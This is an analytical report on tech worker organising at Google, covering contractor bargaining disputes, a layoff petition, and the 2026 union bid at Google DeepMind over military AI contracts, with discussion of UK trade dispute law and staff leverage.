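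Google then refused to bargain. Employers cannot appeal directly against the result of a union election, so to contest one, they refuse to bargain, wait for the board to rule against them and challenge that ruling in court, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The board ordered Google and Cognizant to bargain in January 2024. Google's contract with Cognizant expired in February, ending the team's work. The companies' lawyer later said he believed none of the workers were still at Cognizant. People overseas now do the Austin team's former work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025).

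In April 2025 a federal appeals court cancelled the order and the finding that Google was a joint employer. It held that there was no joint employment left to dispute because the contract had ended, and it did not decide whether the finding had been right. In *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Henderson (2025) called the timing "troubling" because the companies had routinely renewed the contract until around the time the official ruled against them. But the contract had expired on its own terms, and the companies had wanted the case to continue. Henderson also pointed out that they could write future contracts to avoid becoming joint employers.

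The union is now trying again on behalf of writers and designers who produce content for Google through another contractor, Accenture Flex. They voted for the union in 2023, and Google again refused to bargain. On 8 April 2026 the board ordered Google to do so (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026, *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC*). Google had argued that it no longer controlled these workers' conditions because it had stopped setting standards for their wages and benefits in July 2024. The board replied that Google should have raised this earlier. If Google dropped the standards for legal reasons, the workers' success gave it a motive to remove standards that had protected them.

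Google told SHRM, a human resources association, that it would appeal because it does not control the workers' terms of employment. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) sent the challenges to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

Delaying bargaining costs Google little. Under a 1970 precedent, the board does not make employers compensate workers for what they might have gained if bargaining had started when it should have. The union asked the board to overturn this precedent, but two of the three members declined. The board therefore only ordered Google to bargain and to post a notice about workers' rights.

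Contractors have had more success with their direct employers. In December 2024 the Google Help team became the first group represented by the union to win a contract at a Google office, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. By April 2026 the union was negotiating a second contract with Accenture.

#### The petition against layoffs

In July 2026 the union delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures to Pichai's office. The signatories asked Google to guarantee severance pay, offer voluntary exits across the company before forcing anyone out, and let people take severance as extended paid leave. Alphabet had laid off more than 14,000 people since the start of 2023. The union also wanted Google to end performance ratings that workers say follow quotas, though Google denies forcing managers to use a set distribution.

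The signatures came to more than four times the union's claimed membership, but only about 2.4% of Google's workforce. TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) counted nearly 100 people at the rally outside Google's headquarters, far fewer than had signed. Koul, the union's president, said they mostly met closed doors, though a member of Pichai's staff agreed to pass the petition on.

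The union credits its campaign with Google's offers of voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. The timing is consistent with this claim, but Google had its own reasons to prefer volunteers, who are less likely to sue or damage morale. Google has not guaranteed such an offer before the next layoffs.

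### The Tech Workers Coalition's training and contacts

The Tech Workers Coalition trains people and introduces them to each other, but mostly leaves it to them to put pressure on employers. Such training usually teaches people to list their colleagues, talk to them one at a time and judge how much support there is before going public. Many tech workers have never belonged to a union, so few would learn this at work.

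The coalition's results are difficult to measure because any success belongs to another organisation. The clearest examples are UTAW and the committee that Tan joined at Microsoft. The coalition also gives people somewhere to go when a political issue first makes them want to act. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, told KQED in *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* that he kept politics out of the office until Israel's military campaign in Gaza began in 2023. He then joined the coalition and is now one of its core organisers.

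Good training cannot protect an organising group from mass layoffs. Redwine and Tan both worked on a drive at Twitter in 2022, where employees mapped their colleagues' views and quietly built towards a majority. Then Elon Musk bought the company and cut half the workforce. The layoffs fell heavily on teams where the union had organisers, according to Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026), and much of the organising could not continue.

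### Why the victories did not last

In their book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, Tan and Redwine begin with the Twitter drive and ask why the movement's early successes did not give it lasting power. They partly blame a worsening labour market for workers. They told Jacobin that higher interest rates after 2022 made companies less willing to spend on staff, and that executives also wanted to stop their employees' activism. Layoffs hit diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators in particular. Redwine thinks organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025 and has since started to recover, mostly in response to AI.

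Tan and Redwine also blame the usual way of building a union, in which organisers stay quiet until they have a majority and save open conflict for the contract negotiations. When factory workers walk out, production stops, but software can keep running for some time without the people who maintain it. The *New York Times* Tech Guild's well-organised strike on Election Day in 2024 failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations. Tan and Redwine conclude that workers should pick fights over specific grievances much earlier, before anyone mentions a union, to find out where their leverage is. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) introduces their argument as a call to go beyond "a narrow focus on labor law".

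This criticism is persuasive on Twitter and Maven, but it is too hard on the usual method. The Tech Guild reached agreement on its first contract about five weeks after its supposedly failed strike. The usual method also worked for Wikimedia's American staff. And if the labour market did as much damage as Tan and Redwine say, a more confrontational strategy might have failed too. Open conflict can also lead to dismissals, as it did over Nimbus.

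Some gains from public protest have also lasted. About 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. Within a week Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration, and in 2019 it extended the change to all employment disputes. Two of the organisers later said managers had retaliated against them, and both left the company.

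The movement has had the least success in influencing whom companies sell to. Employees helped to end Google's part in Maven and may have helped to restrict one Israeli unit's use of Azure, but they did not gain a right to be consulted about future contracts in either case.

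## The union bid at Google DeepMind

The campaign behind the DeepMind bid began with ordinary workplace complaints and was open to all of Google's UK staff. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and grievance procedures. Unite and UTAW formed a joint organising committee and asked staff to sign a petition. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* proposed bargaining over "pay, hours & holidays" and did not mention military customers.

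The two unions then applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for recognition at Google UK Limited. On 21 November, the committee published its *CAC Outcome* (2025) on the case. The following May, Google said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

### The letter of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the unions announced a narrower bid. They had written to management asking for joint recognition at DeepMind alone. If they succeeded, DeepMind would be the first leading AI laboratory with a recognised union. A week earlier Google had signed its Pentagon contract, which covers the use of Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks.

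The Pentagon deal probably explains the timing of the campaign better than the campaign itself. The JC's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* relays an earlier *Financial Times* report that hundreds of DeepMind staff were trying to unionise. They were already unhappy about Google's work for Israel and its removal of the weapons pledge.

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) made clear that only CWU members at DeepMind took part in the vote, although headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. The CWU reported 98% support but did not give the number of voters. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

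The size of the proposed bargaining unit is also approximate. In May, Nolan put it at around 1,000 staff and the CWU at over 1,000, while Steinhorn gave 1,200 in December. All three figures cover DeepMind's London office. The later figure may reflect hiring or a more careful count, and a dispute over managers like the one at Wikimedia could still change the unit's size.

Google replied on 19 May. It refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, which it called "a standard next step" (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). It also said it valued "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees. The CWU welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months".

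Staff had not won union recognition by the end of the summer. On 12 November UTAW announced a ballot, and on 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon. The Worker Agency publishes Steinhorn's newsletter, *Hard Reset*, which is sympathetic to the organisers.

The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote and that most of those will vote yes. If only 601 people voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, about a quarter of the unit. If turnout were as high as Rockstar's, they would need about 560 yes votes. Meanwhile, Prospect can recruit in the same offices under the access deal Stan described.

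Staff who oppose the union do not appear to have campaigned publicly, and most employees who have spoken to journalists about the bid support it. Opposition could still be substantial, because the no votes at Apple and Rockstar came largely from people who had never explained their views to the press.

### What the staff want

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands:

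- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individuals to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The first demand goes much further than the second. Google's old principles never ruled out selling AI to armed forces, as Time pointed out while they still applied. They also let the company build technology that might cause harm if it judged the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google could therefore restore the promise word for word and keep both customers, as long as it maintained that their uses fell outside the ban.

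DeepMind has already tried an ethics board. Its leaders hoped an independent board would govern how Google used the lab's technology, but Time reports that the board met only once before Google's general AI principles replaced it. In 2021 the same leaders failed to win more autonomy from Google. A new board would need powers that management could not ignore, and the published demands do not specify any.

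The right to refuse is the most modest demand, but it is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. An engineer can decline to work on a targeting system, but what to decline is less clear when the Pentagon uses the same Gemini models as everyone else, since almost any improvement to Gemini helps all its customers. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that management said the Israeli military used their work only for administrative purposes. The employee objected that even administrative use made the killing in Gaza cheaper and faster.

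### Liguori's resignation and the lifelong gag

Sofia Liguori, whose attempts to discuss Project Nimbus at work had failed, was part of the union drive before she left. She worked on using AI to route power more efficiently through electricity grids, not on weapons, but told Ette Media (*'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026) that she had come to feel part of the company's "ethics washing". She objected to working for Google at all, so a right to refuse particular projects would not have resolved her objection.

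Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon deal became public (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). When she formally resigned, she wrote to colleagues urging them to "stay human". She also published the terms of her contract, including the lifelong ban on criticising the company. She told Steinhorn she had found no other leading AI laboratory with such a restrictive clause.

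Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar terms. Dozens joined an internal discussion about them, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on *Washington Post* reporting. Some doubted that Google could legally enforce the clause, and one said that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people".

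Google gave way in stages. An executive first promised not to enforce the clause against former employees. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) then reported that new recruits would no longer face restrictions after leaving, but that existing contracts remained unchanged. By December, according to Steinhorn, Google was considering amending those too. Until it does, current staff have only an executive's promise that the clause won't be enforced after they leave.

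The union can claim some indirect credit at most. The clause was not among its demands in May, and Google made the concession without recognising or bargaining with anyone. Steinhorn attributes the change to Liguori's public campaign. The union drive may have helped by putting worried colleagues in touch with each other, and managers facing a ballot had a reason to avoid looking vindictive. If the clause was hard to enforce anyway, Google also lost little by conceding, whereas it would lose far more by giving up a Pentagon contract.

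### How hard the researchers are to replace

Google's conduct supports Steinhorn's claim that DeepMind's researchers are scarce. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that the company was keeping some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year. An employer has little reason to do this with people it can easily replace. Steinhorn's sources also say that DeepMind, unlike Alphabet as a whole, has not had layoffs in years.

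But the same restrictions weaken a researcher's threat to leave. Someone who would have to sit out a year in a fast-moving field may decide to stay, and if they leave, Google still keeps their skills from rivals in the meantime.

The claim that Google could not train replacements in time is less convincing. If models change so quickly, existing staff must keep relearning their jobs too, and a recruit from another leading laboratory would already know much of what existing staff know. A bargaining unit of 1,200 probably includes many people who are easier to replace than the best-known researchers.

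Scarce skills have not given individual researchers enough leverage to stop military contracts. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls sending a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Managers had insisted that Google would not sign. Turner thinks the effort may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but Google signed anyway and Turner resigned. IBTimes UK reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work in October alone. None of these departures ended a contract, so the union's case depends on many people acting at once.

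### Whether enough of them would act together

The best public measure of support for collective action is the employees' letter against the Pentagon deal. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that DeepMind staff largely coordinated it and that about two fifths of the 600 or more signatories came from Google's AI division. That makes roughly 240 people, some of them outside London. The letter also had support among senior managers, with about 20 directors and vice-presidents signing openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

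If most of those 240 worked in London and voted yes, the union would be close to winning on a low turnout. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than stopping work. In May, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve Gemini significantly while presumably carrying on with the rest of their jobs. There has been no public sign of one since. Liguori, who thinks AI companies could not afford a strike, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike".

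A research strike would appeal to people who are reluctant to walk out, because breakthroughs are unpredictable and a manager would struggle to prove that someone was holding one back. For the same reason, strikers would struggle to show Google the effect of their action or to check that colleagues were taking part. An open strike would be more visible, but its effects might be slow. Liguori argues that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, but the *New York Times* Tech Guild's strike suggests that software can keep running through the first days of a walkout.

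Tech workers also have little tradition of collective action. A former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven told Fortune (2026) that tech staff had never been particularly well organised and that layoffs had weakened them further. The DeepMind organisers remain anonymous and say they took inspiration from Serbia's leaderless student movement. Anonymity protects them from retaliation but may make it harder to persuade cautious colleagues to take a risk alongside them.

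Supporters of the bid want different things. Some joined over Gaza and others over authoritarian governments in general, including that of the United States. The earlier Google UK campaign was about layoffs and pay. Someone who votes yes hoping for better treatment at work might not strike to cancel a defence contract.

### What they may legally bargain and strike over

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management argues that staff could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is broadly right about compulsory recognition. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a CAC order requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree otherwise. The unions' own petition at Google UK listed the same subjects.

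If Google is legally required to recognise the union, it will have to negotiate over pay but can refuse to discuss its military customers. A voluntary agreement can cover more, and the one that Rockstar's staff rejected would have covered AI. DeepMind's staff could seek a similar agreement, perhaps by accepting a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse certain work, but Google would not have to agree.

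A British union does not need recognition to call a strike, but it needs a "trade dispute". The 1992 Act defines this as a dispute between workers and their employer that relates wholly or mainly to certain subjects. These go beyond pay, hours and holidays to include other terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work and discipline. If a strike falls outside the definition, the employer can ask a court to stop it and can sue the union, and the strikers lose their special protection against dismissal.

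A right to refuse fits the definition fairly well. It would be a term in each person's contract that determined what work a manager could assign and whether the company could discipline someone for saying no. A demand that Google stop supplying the Israeli military is about the company's choice of customers. Staff may have the same moral reasons for both demands, but the second would be much harder to defend in court as the main purpose of a strike.

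The Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *BBC v Hearn* (1977). A broadcasting union had threatened to stop the transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa to protest against apartheid, and the court held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

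UTAW could not rely on Denning's suggestion with much confidence. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by asking the employer to write its demand into contracts. Parliament also tightened the definition of a trade dispute that year by adding the words "wholly or mainly". A strike for a right to refuse would have to be about a right that members actually wanted to use.

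UTAW's publicity could weaken its legal position. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes a CWU statement from May saying that the workers were "seeking an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military". Google's lawyers could cite that statement as evidence of a later strike's real purpose. Research strikes are also legally risky, because staff who deliberately withhold work outside a lawful dispute may be breaking their contracts.

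Even if a strike won staff the right to refuse work, it would not cancel any contract. Enough refusals by specialists could make a contract difficult to carry out, but Google could assign the work to people who did not object.

### Whether Google could manage without London

DeepMind has its headquarters in London and, according to Steinhorn, does much of its research and development there. It also has about a dozen offices elsewhere in Europe and in North America. Google could shift some projects to those offices during a strike, but researchers who already have other work would have to take them over. A permanent move would take longer and would probably drive away some of the people Google wants to keep.

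Google can also reorganise teams without closing an office. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. There is no evidence that the union prompted the move, but similar transfers could take people out of the bargaining unit or give sensitive work to teams the union does not represent.

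The staff have less leverage over the Pentagon contract because the models already exist. A strike might delay the next version of Gemini, but the military would still have the current one. Google may not be able to restrict its use either. Turner wrote after the deal that Google "can't veto usage", according to Fortune, and the employees' letter warned that Google could not monitor what happened on classified networks cut off from the public internet. A compromise would be difficult because Google could not easily keep the Pentagon as a customer and also police how it uses the technology.

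If Google withdrew, the Pentagon would have other suppliers. It announced agreements with six other AI companies at the same time, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court.

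DeepMind's staff are demanding that Google take no part in the use of AI for war. Rivals could do the work instead, which is a strong objection to the idea that the staff could keep AI out of war altogether, but a weaker one to this demand. Google employees got the company to withdraw from Maven, even though other companies continued the project. Anthropic's treatment may matter more than the availability of rivals, because it gives Google's managers a reason to fear refusing the Pentagon. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always worked indirectly, by making controversial projects too damaging to continue. The staff would now have to threaten Google with a greater loss than the Pentagon could impose.

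AI may reduce DeepMind researchers' bargaining power. The former employee who spoke to Fortune said companies hope that AI will replace engineers, and the DeepMind organisers are worried enough to want a union before Google can claim that AI will replace researchers too. Automation would weaken both the threat to leave and the threat to strike. A recognised union could still bargain over redundancies and pay, but with much less leverage.
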